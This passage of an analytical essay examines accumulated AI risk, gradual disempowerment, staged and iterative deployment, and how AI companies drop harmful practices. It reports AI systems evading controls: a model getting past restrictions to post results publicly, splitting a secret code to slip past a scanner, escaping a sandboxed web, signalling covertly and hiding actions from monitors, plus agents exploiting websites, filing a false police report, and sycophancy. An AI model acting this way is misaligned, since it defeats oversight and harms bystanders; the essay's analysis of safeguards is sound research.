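Gradual disempowerment fits the second condition only partly. A manager may see clearly where the industry is heading and still adopt AI because rivals have done so. The manager doesn't resist because doing so alone would be a disadvantage, whatever the size of the step. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea to everyday chatbot use, which fits the condition better. A chatbot's reply to an unhappy user may acknowledge the distress, offer a plausible interpretation and break no rule, but harm can still develop over a long series of such replies.

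Kasirzadeh's argument depends on a threshold, whereas Kulveit and colleagues leave open whether and where tipping points exist. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a formal model of firms, shows how a threshold could arise. Under some conditions, firms mix people and machines and gradually reduce the human share as AI improves. Under others, every firm is either all human or all machine, and the human firms disappear once machine production becomes cheaper. If human firms can make a product for $100, a fall in the machine cost from $150 to $101 may change nothing, while a further fall to $99 can eliminate them. Employment figures would give little warning of this, but the falling cost of machine production would.

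### Whether humanity will choose its future

Both papers describe harm, but competition can also have results that nobody chose and that aren't clearly bad. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition leads to a world that almost no one would have chosen. His example is farming, which produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering. Farmers therefore outnumbered foragers and tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Foragers gradually had to move, die or take up farming.

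Assadi thinks preventing such a future would require one of three things. A world government could ban harmful practices that give an advantage. Strong coordination between states could achieve the same without a single ruler. If defence became much easier than attack, groups could ignore their competitors, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands could before farmers had ships to reach them.

He turns this into a lower limit on the probability of an evolutionary future by multiplying the chances that each safeguard will be missing, given that the previous ones are. He offers no figures, but chances of 70, 60 and 80 per cent, for example, would give a limit of about 34 per cent. Adding a 10 per cent chance that humanity would first die out or lose power to uncontrolled AI would lower the limit to about 30 per cent. The calculation depends on the assumption that nothing else could prevent the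 outcome.

Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, Assadi thinks selection on institutions is fairly weak today, because technology changes before any one set of practices has time to take over. Countries can therefore keep costly policies, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He expects selection pressure to return if technological change slows, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect AI itself to bring it. Assadi also thinks AI could help, since systems with stable goals might preserve a society's values indefinitely. That would count as humanity choosing its future even if only a small group had set the goals.

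### Would institutions adapt?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both papers for treating the public as passive. He says they include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would slow them. This is somewhat unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues describe societies slowly learning to deal with spam and online radicalisation. But neither paper estimates how fast societies learn, and both conclusions depend on that learning being too slow.

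Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's labour protections might soften the effects of job losses, and China's government controls AI deployment more tightly than the American government does. Such differences would preserve some of the variety that Hanson thinks the world is losing. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries that hold back may fall behind, leaving the strongest economies where people have the least influence. That would follow only if removing people brings a large and lasting advantage.

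The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI will transform society over decades. Inventing a method, building useful products and reorganising work around them are separate steps, and the last is usually slow. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners rearranged buildings and work to suit electric motors. The argument is about how fast organisations can change, so rapid improvement in the models does not refute it.

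Gradual disempowerment does not depend on speed. Slow diffusion gives people time to correct mistakes, but if every handover is hard to reverse, slower change only postpones the result and may make it harder to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor list inequality, concentrated power, a declining press and weakening democracy among AI's systemic risks, and think these matter more than sudden catastrophe if AI is a normal technology. They differ from Kulveit and colleagues mainly in expecting people to stay in control, with much human work becoming supervision of AI.

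In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the legal scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey (2025) doubt that institutions will be able to adapt. They focus on civic institutions such as the courts, universities and a free press, which correct their own mistakes because people inside them acquire expertise, argue with one another and answer for their decisions. They argue that AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decisions and isolates people. If a newspaper replaces its junior reporters with AI, for instance, it may publish just as much for years, but it will have fewer people who can recognise a false story. This bears on the fourth condition because society relies on these institutions, among others, to detect and remove harm.

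Hartzog and Silbey go too far in calling current AI systems a death sentence for such institutions. Their essay identifies ways AI could do damage but does not measure how often it does. A university that uses AI to transcribe old letters may gain expertise, and a fair count would include such cases.

### Would people notice and act?

Resistance to new technology is common. Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters whose 2023 strike was partly about AI. The screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI. The Luddites had little lasting effect, and the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a future government could use AI to suppress unrest, without needing soldiers who might refuse orders.

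Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and fear of AI might likewise cause sudden conflict long before machines could run a society. If so, public alarm could interrupt gradual disempowerment but would bring dangers of its own.

Assadi gives two examples of people coordinating without a ruler. In the Turkish fishing town of Alanya, licensed fishers drew lots for numbered spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best places and could see who was cheating. Countries also agreed to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Both problems were easier than limiting AI, because the fishers could watch each other and industry could develop substitutes for CFCs. A company can delegate decisions to AI in private, and it may give up a lot of profit if it stops.

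Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, each firm would still be under pressure to delegate more than its rivals. Some readers nonetheless think well-behaved AI would be enough to prevent the harm. In an exchange under *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one participant calls the current technical plans necessary but not sufficient, and another disagrees, citing corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Corrigible AI would help people who wanted to reverse a decision, but it would not remove the pressure to delegate.

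### Testing the scenarios

Critics can fairly ask what evidence would disprove either argument. To the objection that her model is too complex to use, Kasirzadeh replies that its complexity is an advantage because the world is complex too. But a realistic model still has to rule out some outcomes, and she accepts that the hypothesis needs simulations and better measurement.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation. It is hard to distinguish AI helping people from AI displacing them. If AI drafts every decision in two companies, but managers in one reject a fifth of the drafts and managers in the other never read them, the measure of corporate decisions might be the same for both. There is also no agreed baseline, because people have never had full control over their societies.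 Even in a democracy, a majority of voters cannot simply order a particular company to switch off a data centre. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework to define it, and warns that people might not detect the loss until they had already given up authority.

Two other recent papers have begun to supply definitions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures one person's loss from relying on an AI adviser as what they could have achieved alone minus what they can expect to achieve after following the advice, both judged by their original goals. The paper leaves changes in those goals to future work, although such changes are central to Kulveit and colleagues' fears about culture.

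*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. If the probability of losing influence were 50 per cent, and the probability of then being unable to regain it were 20 per cent, the probability of permanent disempowerment would be 10 per cent. Evidence that people are delegating more to AI mainly helps estimate the first probability. The second depends on whether people could still take the work back, which a company could test by running a department without AI for a week.

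Kulveit and colleagues' argument also implies a prediction that researchers could check before any catastrophe. Where governments come to depend less on their citizens' work and taxes, those citizens should lose political influence compared with citizens of similar places where governments still depend on them. If several countries went through this change and their citizens kept their influence, the argument would be much weaker.

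Existing probability estimates offer little help. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, but this is one person's judgement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the closest survey, covers 2,778 researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. The questions did not separate gradual routes from sudden ones, so a researcher who answered 5 per cent may have been thinking only of a sudden takeover.

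## Planned staged deployment compared with unplanned change

People can introduce a technology in planned steps and check the effects of each before taking the next, instead of letting it spread and hoping that something removes the harmful results. Philosophers and political scientists argued for small steps long before AI companies did, but they disagreed about how much planning the steps need.

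### The case for small steps

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper contrasted utopian engineering, which redesigns a whole society from a blueprint, with piecemeal engineering, which changes one institution at a time. If a single reform of health insurance goes wrong, the damage is limited and people can put it right. Popper wrote in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that reformers should compare the results they expected with the results they got, and avoid reforms so complex that nobody can tell which part caused which result. If a government changes school funding, exams and the leaving age in the same year, any of the three could explain a fall in marks.

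The political scientist Charles Lindblom wanted less planning than Popper. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), he imagines an official in charge of inflation policy who tries to rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and rate every possible policy against them. He thought this could work only for very simple problems. In practice, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the current policy, choose one, and adjust it later. Lindblom also argued that every important interest has a watchdog somewhere in the political system, so the process can protect values that no single official considers.

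The Ithaca railway shows the weakness of this argument. The travellers' choices were small and easy to revise, but no watchdog defended their interest in having a train in bad weather. People are least likely to have a watchdog when a harm is spread thinly over many of them. Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that muddling through works only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and both the problems and the means of solving them change slowly. A fast-moving technology does not meet the last of these conditions.

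David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. He noted that a British royal commission in the early days of motoring thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Deploying a technology in small steps avoids this problem only if the harm appears before the technology becomes too hard to withdraw. If a harm takes five years to appear and people come to depend on the product within two, a one-year trial will miss the harm, and a trial long enough to detect it may do so only after the product has become too hard to withdraw.

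A planned sequence of steps therefore needs four things:

- **A forecast:** what the step should do, and what might go wrong.
- **A measure:** a way to find out what it did.
- **A stopping rule:** a result, fixed in advance, that would halt or reverse the sequence.
- **A way back:** a practical means of undoing the step.

Suppose a city closes a street to cars for three months, using barriers that a lorry can take away. It forecasts 10 per cent more traffic on nearby streets, promises to reopen the street if the increase exceeds 20 per cent, and counts the cars. The city doesn't need a plan for its whole road network to do this. Without the promise, officials could see a 25 per cent increase and decide afterwards that it was acceptable.

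### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing successive models so that the company and society can learn from each. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Gradual change would give people time to experience the benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes were relatively low. The company wanted to avoid humanity having only "one shot to get it right". It said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted.

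OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) adds that laboratory tests cannot reveal every way people will use or abuse a model, so the company releases its systems to a steadily broadening group. It also spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training, before releasing it publicly. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) treats AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, which would let developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. The company concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive".

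The usefulness of iterative deployment depends on how much each model resembles the next. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, interviewed in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), said that it works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor. He was not convinced that the changes between OpenAI's systems would always be so small.

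Past releases may also have been harmless for a reason that no longer holds. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous capabilities, says the company had until then been confident that its models were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked because the models were limited. If the models were too weak to do severe harm, their record is poor evidence that safeguards will work for stronger ones.

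In staged deployment, a company can withhold a model from everyone who does not yet have it. In iterative deployment, the next step is usually a more capable model, and many of the lessons come from people already using the previous one. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that AI at about the current level "should diffuse everywhere" and expects advanced AI to become a utility on a par with electricity, clean water or food. It also calls for AI companies and governments to keep measuring AI's effects, because its impact on jobs has been hard to anticipate. Those measurements could improve the next model or the next law, but a government that found serious harm could not easily withdraw AI once people relied on it as they do on electricity.

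### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. OpenAI's post *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says this was partly because people could use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. In a May update to the post, the company described a "staged release" meant to give people time to assess the models and evaluate the effects after each stage. It released four versions over nine months, each larger than the last.

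| Stage in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The full model could help people produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale |
| May | 355 million | The risk of misuse was higher than for the small version but substantially lower than for the full one |
| August | 774 million | In one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles |
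| November | 1.5 billion | There was no strong evidence of misuse so far |

The release had a forecast and several measures, but only a vague stopping rule. In August, OpenAI said that findings from its research partners, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to release the full model, but it did not say how much misuse would be too much. In November, it reported that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, and that its own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which was not accurate enough to rely on alone. It released the full model anyway. That may have been the right decision, but because OpenAI had not fixed a limit in advance, nobody could say whether the results met the conditions for release.

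OpenAI also could not reverse a release, because people who have downloaded a model can keep and copy it. They can run it privately too, which limits what its developer can observe. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

The delay also depended on other laboratories. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis based partly on interviews, Shevlane found that several companies followed OpenAI's example, including AI21, which thought the fears of fake news were exaggerated. But two students trained their own version with $500,000 worth of free computing from Google. One of them said most of it was wasted and that a patient person could do the job for under $10,000. By November other developers had released larger models, so the last stage of OpenAI's schedule was controlling access to something people could get elsewhere. OpenAI still completed the schedule to provide a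 test case of a full staged release.

Few outsiders could study the larger versions early. OpenAI named four partner research groups, whose projects needed its approval. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to choose who gets early access to a model, because testers chosen by the company might fear losing access if they report unflattering results. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, presents the time between releases as a chance to analyse risks and benefits while the models grew.

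OpenAI later explained its caution differently. *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes it to a belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap, which called for treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who helped plan the release, disputed this. According to Nolan, he said the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and that none of it assumed a sudden leap.

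The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of the motive, because they discuss fake news and spam and don't mention a leap to AGI. They support his account of the plan less clearly, because in the February post OpenAI announced only that it would withhold the model and discuss the strategy again in six months, and the term "staged release" appeared in May.

Brundage's larger concern was the burden of proof. He feared that OpenAI would keep releasing models unless it had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Small trials are often inconclusive, and after an inconclusive trial, a company that stops only on proof of harm will continue, while one that continues only on proof of safety will stop.

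### The restricted releases of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company formed a consortium called Project Glasswing, which included Amazon Web Services, to strengthen existing code against such attacks. This stage mainly gave defenders a head start. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model in its Opus series, according to a statement quoted by WaveSpeed, an AI vendor.

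On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards against hacking infrastructure and against questions about sensitive biology. Partners who already had Mythos Preview got a separate model, Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fortune (2026) adds that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. The timing does not show that money drove the decision, since the new safeguards may have been ready by then. Outsiders could better judge the reasons for a release if a company said, when it restricted a model, what test result would end the restriction.

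OpenAI had a written threshold before it released GPT-6 Astra. Its framework calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had. The framework allowed release only after stronger safeguards were in place, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it built and tested them. OpenAI itself decided when those safeguards were good enough.

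Astra's release then had two overlapping sets of stages. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most powerful hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the American government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. The company said it would watch how the model performed and widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" between helping defenders and limiting misuse. That explains the stage's purpose but is too vague to serve as a stopping rule.

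OpenAI rolled out the general version faster. On 3 September it went to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days may be enough to find a broken safeguard or a monitor that keeps interrupting legitimate work, but that is too short to reveal effects on jobs, education or public debate. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says that substantial research on social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

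### How often a stage changed the outcome

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the clearest example of a deployment stage that worked. OpenAI had built a model to work alone for long periods, and first gave it to a limited group of its own staff. The model did things that earlier tests had not covered, such as looking for ways around restrictions that had stopped previous models. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, and replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

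Even this small trial had an effect that OpenAI could not undo. Its staff had told the model to share some results only on the company's internal chat, but the model got past the restrictions and posted them on a public site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The method was a harmless improvement in training small language models, but a dangerous method could have spread in the same way.

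Other cases offer less evidence that stages change decisions. All three later stages of the GPT-2 release went ahead. In 2022, Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the model's weights (its learned parameters) later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update only after all users had it. Internal tests and an earlier security incident led to Astra's delay, including a pause in some training, before the first customers had access.

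These cases are well known, so they cannot show how often stages work in general. Companies may also cancel releases that nobody hears about. As a rough comparison, about nine in ten medicines that enter human trials never reach the market. Many fail because they don't work well enough, and some because the company loses interest, so the figure does not measure danger avoided. But it shows that a failed stage regularly ends a project, even after a company has spent heavily on it.

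### What a small trial cannot show

Statisticians use the "rule of three" to interpret a trial in which no one was harmed. If each user has a probability p of suffering harm, the probability that none of n users does is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So if 10,000 people use a product without harm, then at the 95 per cent confidence limit the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be 360,000 people. To rule out a rate of one in a million, a company would need about 3 million users without a case of harm.

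The calculation assumes that the company notices every harm. If it notices only one in ten, the limit rises to about 30 in 10,000, or 3.6 million people among 1.2 billion. The rule also applies to tests of the model itself. In OpenAI's simulations based on the Hugging Face break-in, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack forbidden targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. If there were 100 tests, for example, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. Real situations may also differ from the simulated ones.

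A small increase in a harm that is already common is also hard to detect, because chance variation can hide it. Suppose 1 per cent of people would become depressed during a trial anyway, and a chatbot raises this to 1.2 per cent. With 10,000 users and 10,000 non-users, researchers would expect 120 cases against 100. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 15, so they could easily miss the effect. Among 1.2 billion users, the same increase would mean 2.4 million more people with depression.

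Some harms do not exist in a small trial. An antibiotic may cure nearly every patient in a trial of 3,000, while resistance spreads only after millions have taken it. Similarly, a few thousand job applicants who use AI to write their letters may get more interviews. If every applicant does the same, the advantage disappears, and employers can no longer tell from a letter who writes well. A trial with only the first few thousand applicants would have measured the benefit accurately without revealing the later problem.

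Testing changes separately can also miss interactions between them, as OpenAI suspected after the GPT-4o update. Releasing the complete product to a small group tests the combination that people will use, but not how it works alongside other companies' products. The blood-pressure drug mibefradil, for example, passed its trials and went on sale in the United States in 1997. Its maker withdrew it a year later because it interacted dangerously with many other medicines.

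A trial can become hard to reverse even while it is going well. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested so strongly at losing the older model that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Businesses can become dependent in a more lasting way. A publisher that has dismissed its translators could stop using an AI translator immediately, but it would need months to rebuild the department.

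Baselines can shift too. The biologist Daniel Pauly pointed out in 1995 that each generation of fisheries scientists tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so they underestimated the long decline. OpenAI made a similar comparison at the last stage of GPT-2's release, when it said the small increase in credibility over the previous version made it more inclined to release the full model. Readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. The increase was 0.19 points over the last step, compared with 0.84 over the last two. If a company accepts any model that is no more than 3 per cent more persuasive than the one before, persuasiveness can double in 24 releases.

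### Lessons from medicine and environmental law

Drug regulators expect trials to miss some harms. A new medicine is usually tested first on a few dozen people, then on a few hundred, then on as many as several thousand. The regulator then decides whether it can be sold, and doctors and companies report problems afterwards. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 patients can miss a harm that affects one in 1,000.

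Follow-up after approval therefore finds many safety problems. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 medicines that the American regulator approved between 2001 and 2010. Of these, 71 (32 per cent) later received a serious new warning or safety notice, or were withdrawn from the market. There were only three withdrawals. The first such event typically came about four years after approval, a much longer interval than the gaps between stages in recent AI releases.

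Follow-up can still fail if nobody acts on an early sign of harm. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. In a trial reported in 2000, patients taking it had more heart attacks than those taking another painkiller, naproxen, but Merck, which made Vioxx, suggested that naproxen had protected the comparison group. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial found that patients taking it had about twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes of those taking a placebo. The difference became clear only after about 18 months of treatment.

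Drug trials and AI companies examine one product at a time, whereas environmental law has tried to address the combined effects of many projects. American regulations of 1978 required federal agencies to consider a project's cumulative impact, meaning its effect combined with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects. The definition covered serious damage from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". In the Everglades, such an assessment would have added each new farm's phosphorus to what the canals already carried. European Union law likewise requires developers to consider their projects' effects together with those of other existing and approved projects.

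The result of a cumulative assessment depends on where it starts and what it includes. If officials treat a half-drained marsh as the starting point, they leave out the damage already done. Legal support for the American approach has also weakened. The White House withdrew the regulations in 2025. That year, the Supreme Court also ruled that an agency approving a railway in Utah did not have to assess the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage.

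An equivalent for AI would measure a whole activity across companies. Ten firms might each sell a hiring tool that screens 6 per cent of a country's job applications. Each firm's trial could look harmless, but together the tools would screen 60 per cent. If they shared the same bias, an applicant wrongly rejected by one would probably be rejected by the others too. No single firm has the data to discover this, so a regulator or a shared research body would have to collect it.

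### When stages become accumulation

Staged deployment helps most with the fourth condition for accumulated harm, that nothing removes harmful changes fast enough. With a stopping rule and a way to reverse changes, people can remove the harmful ones, provided they use them. Staged deployment also helps with the second condition, that each change is too small to notice, because it gives someone the job of looking. That person still has to compare the result with a fixed starting point, as with the Örby field.

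Staged deployment only partly addresses the third condition, interaction. A trial can reveal interactions among changes within one product, but not those between products or between a product and the institutions around it. Staging does little about the first condition, that harmful changes keep arising. It could make them more frequent if companies feel safer and try riskier things. Rasmussen expected people to respond this way to any added safety margin.

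A series of carefully planned stages becomes unplanned accumulation when nobody decides on the total change. Iterative deployment is at particular risk because it has no last stage. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a critique of the company's 2025 document, raises the concern that steps which each make sense locally can lead to gradual disempowerment when companies are competing. Small risks also add up over a long series. If each release has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing serious harm that its trial misses, the chance of at least one such harm over 24 releases is about 38 per cent.

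OpenAI noticed the same problem in its long-running model. A scanner blocked the model for using a secret access code, so the model split the code into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later. The company concluded that a monitor should check what outcome a sequence of actions is leading to, as well as whether each action is allowed.

The same question applies to a sequence of releases. For example, a government could limit the share of welfare decisions that officials make without reading the AI's reasoning, and each year compare that share with its level in the year before the first system arrived. If the share started at zero and each new system added 2 percentage points, the eleventh system would exceed a 20 per cent limit and trigger a review. The government would also need to keep enough trained staff to take the work back.

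## What removes harmful practices in AI development

AI companies are always giving things up. They retire models, abandon training runs and replace their tests. Whether this keeps harm from accumulating depends on which practices disappear and how soon, so any candidate for a selection mechanism has to face four questions:

1. What varies between companies, models or versions?
2. What disappears?
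3. Do harmful practices disappear sooner than harmless ones?
4. Do they disappear faster than new ones arise?

### Absent selection and selection for the wrong thing

Selection against harm may be almost absent, as Hanson thinks it is for shared norms today, or selection may favour harmful changes, as in the gradual disempowerment scenario. The geneticist George Price's equation distinguishes the two cases. Let h be the harm a practice does and w the number of copies it leaves in each round of imitation. If copying is accurate, average harm changes by Cov(w, h)/w̄ per round, where w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, h), is positive if more harmful practices leave more copies.

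Suppose half of all chatbots flatter their users. If companies copy both kinds equally often, the covariance between flattery and copying is zero, and the share of flattering chatbots changes only by chance. If companies copy flattering chatbots 20 per cent less often than the others, the share falls to about 10 per cent after ten rounds. If they copy them 20 per cent more often, it rises to 86 per cent. Competition cannot reduce flattery that has no effect on copying until someone measures the harm. If flattery makes a chatbot more likely to be copied, companies have to compete on something else before flattery will decline.

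### Customers and competitors

Markets select among products, prices and terms of use, and remove what buyers won't pay for. If a careless AI agent wipes a buyer's database, the buyer may well change supplier. The buyer has much less reason to leave if the agent damages a stranger's database.

In 2026, Anthropic lost a very large customer, the US government, because it restricted how its models could be used. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump said in February that he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled it a supply-chain risk. A district court called the government's actions retaliation, but an appeals panel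 upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In the prospectus it published in October to sell shares to the public, the company warns that the dispute may lead other customers to delay or forgo buying. People who think a private firm should not limit lawful military use will say the market removed a bad practice. Whether or not they are right, the dispute was over who sets the terms of use, and its outcome did not depend on any record of harm.

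Competition also discourages delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that pausing training could postpone revenue and leave it behind its rivals. Careful firms may also be blamed for other firms' accidents. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports the prospectus's warning that a serious incident involving any advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation. If customers blame every firm, each gains less from being safer than its rivals but has a reason to want common standards.

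### Benchmarks and ratings

Developers discard low-scoring versions of a model before release, so scores remove unsuccessful versions sooner than customers can. The site LMArena ranks models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a paper led by the research group Cohere Labs, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and chance typically moved a score by 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high. A developer that publishes only its highest-scoring version is therefore selecting partly for luck.

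Ratings can also select for agreeable answers, as they may have done in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as suggesting that sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the question also judges the answer. If he is right, having somebody else judge would change what the ratings reward without weakening selection. Lambert also points out that ChatGPT's memory makes sycophancy worse for some users, and that testing for this requires inventing users with different histories, which can never cover everyone.

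Training can also select for the wrong behaviour. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that Anthropic's agents exploited flaws in websites, including American government ones, and got around paywalls during internal tests. One agent sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. Anthropic blamed shortcomings in its training environments, the artificial settings in which models practise tasks, which may have taught the models that finding loopholes would be rewarded. Training strengthens whichever behaviours score well, so if an environment gives full marks to an agent that bypasses a barrier, more training makes the habit stronger.

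### Tests, frameworks and pauses

A safety framework is a company's written rule about what its tests must show before it trains or releases a model. A failed test can stop a release or a training run, and it is closer to a measure of danger than sales or ratings are. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work more than once in 2026:

- **July:** After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each workload before letting it resume.
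- **August:** OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the break-in and Astra's possible hacking ability as reasons. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.
- **By 1 September:** Anthropic paused some of its own training after Claude took unauthorised actions online, as Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported. The pause covered its riskier training environments.
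- **20 September:** A model found a way out of OpenAI's closed copy of the web through a misconfigured address system. OpenAI paused its most advanced training until 1 October, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).
- **Late September:** OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed safety tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*.
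- **October:** Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a new base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft.

OpenAI repaired the September flaw in 11 days, whereas governments can take decades to drop a rule. But the escape came only ten weeks after the July break-in, even though OpenAI had already spent weeks strengthening its defences. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its systems. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use unnoticed, but they found previously unknown software flaws and a hidden way to signal to one another through a processor's memory.

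On 22 October, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though neither group had checked the fixes. The record therefore shows how quickly OpenAI repairs known flaws, but nobody has estimated how quickly new ones arise.

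Under one of its new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if the company's monitors flag a likely breach of a critical boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, the reverse of the policy Miles Brundage feared, under which releases continue until someone proves danger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model must also pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before public release. OpenAI admits that these requirements slow releases.

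The company also writes these rules and can change them. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. That revision may well be stricter, but Anthropic loosened its own policy in one respect. In 2023 it had promised to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

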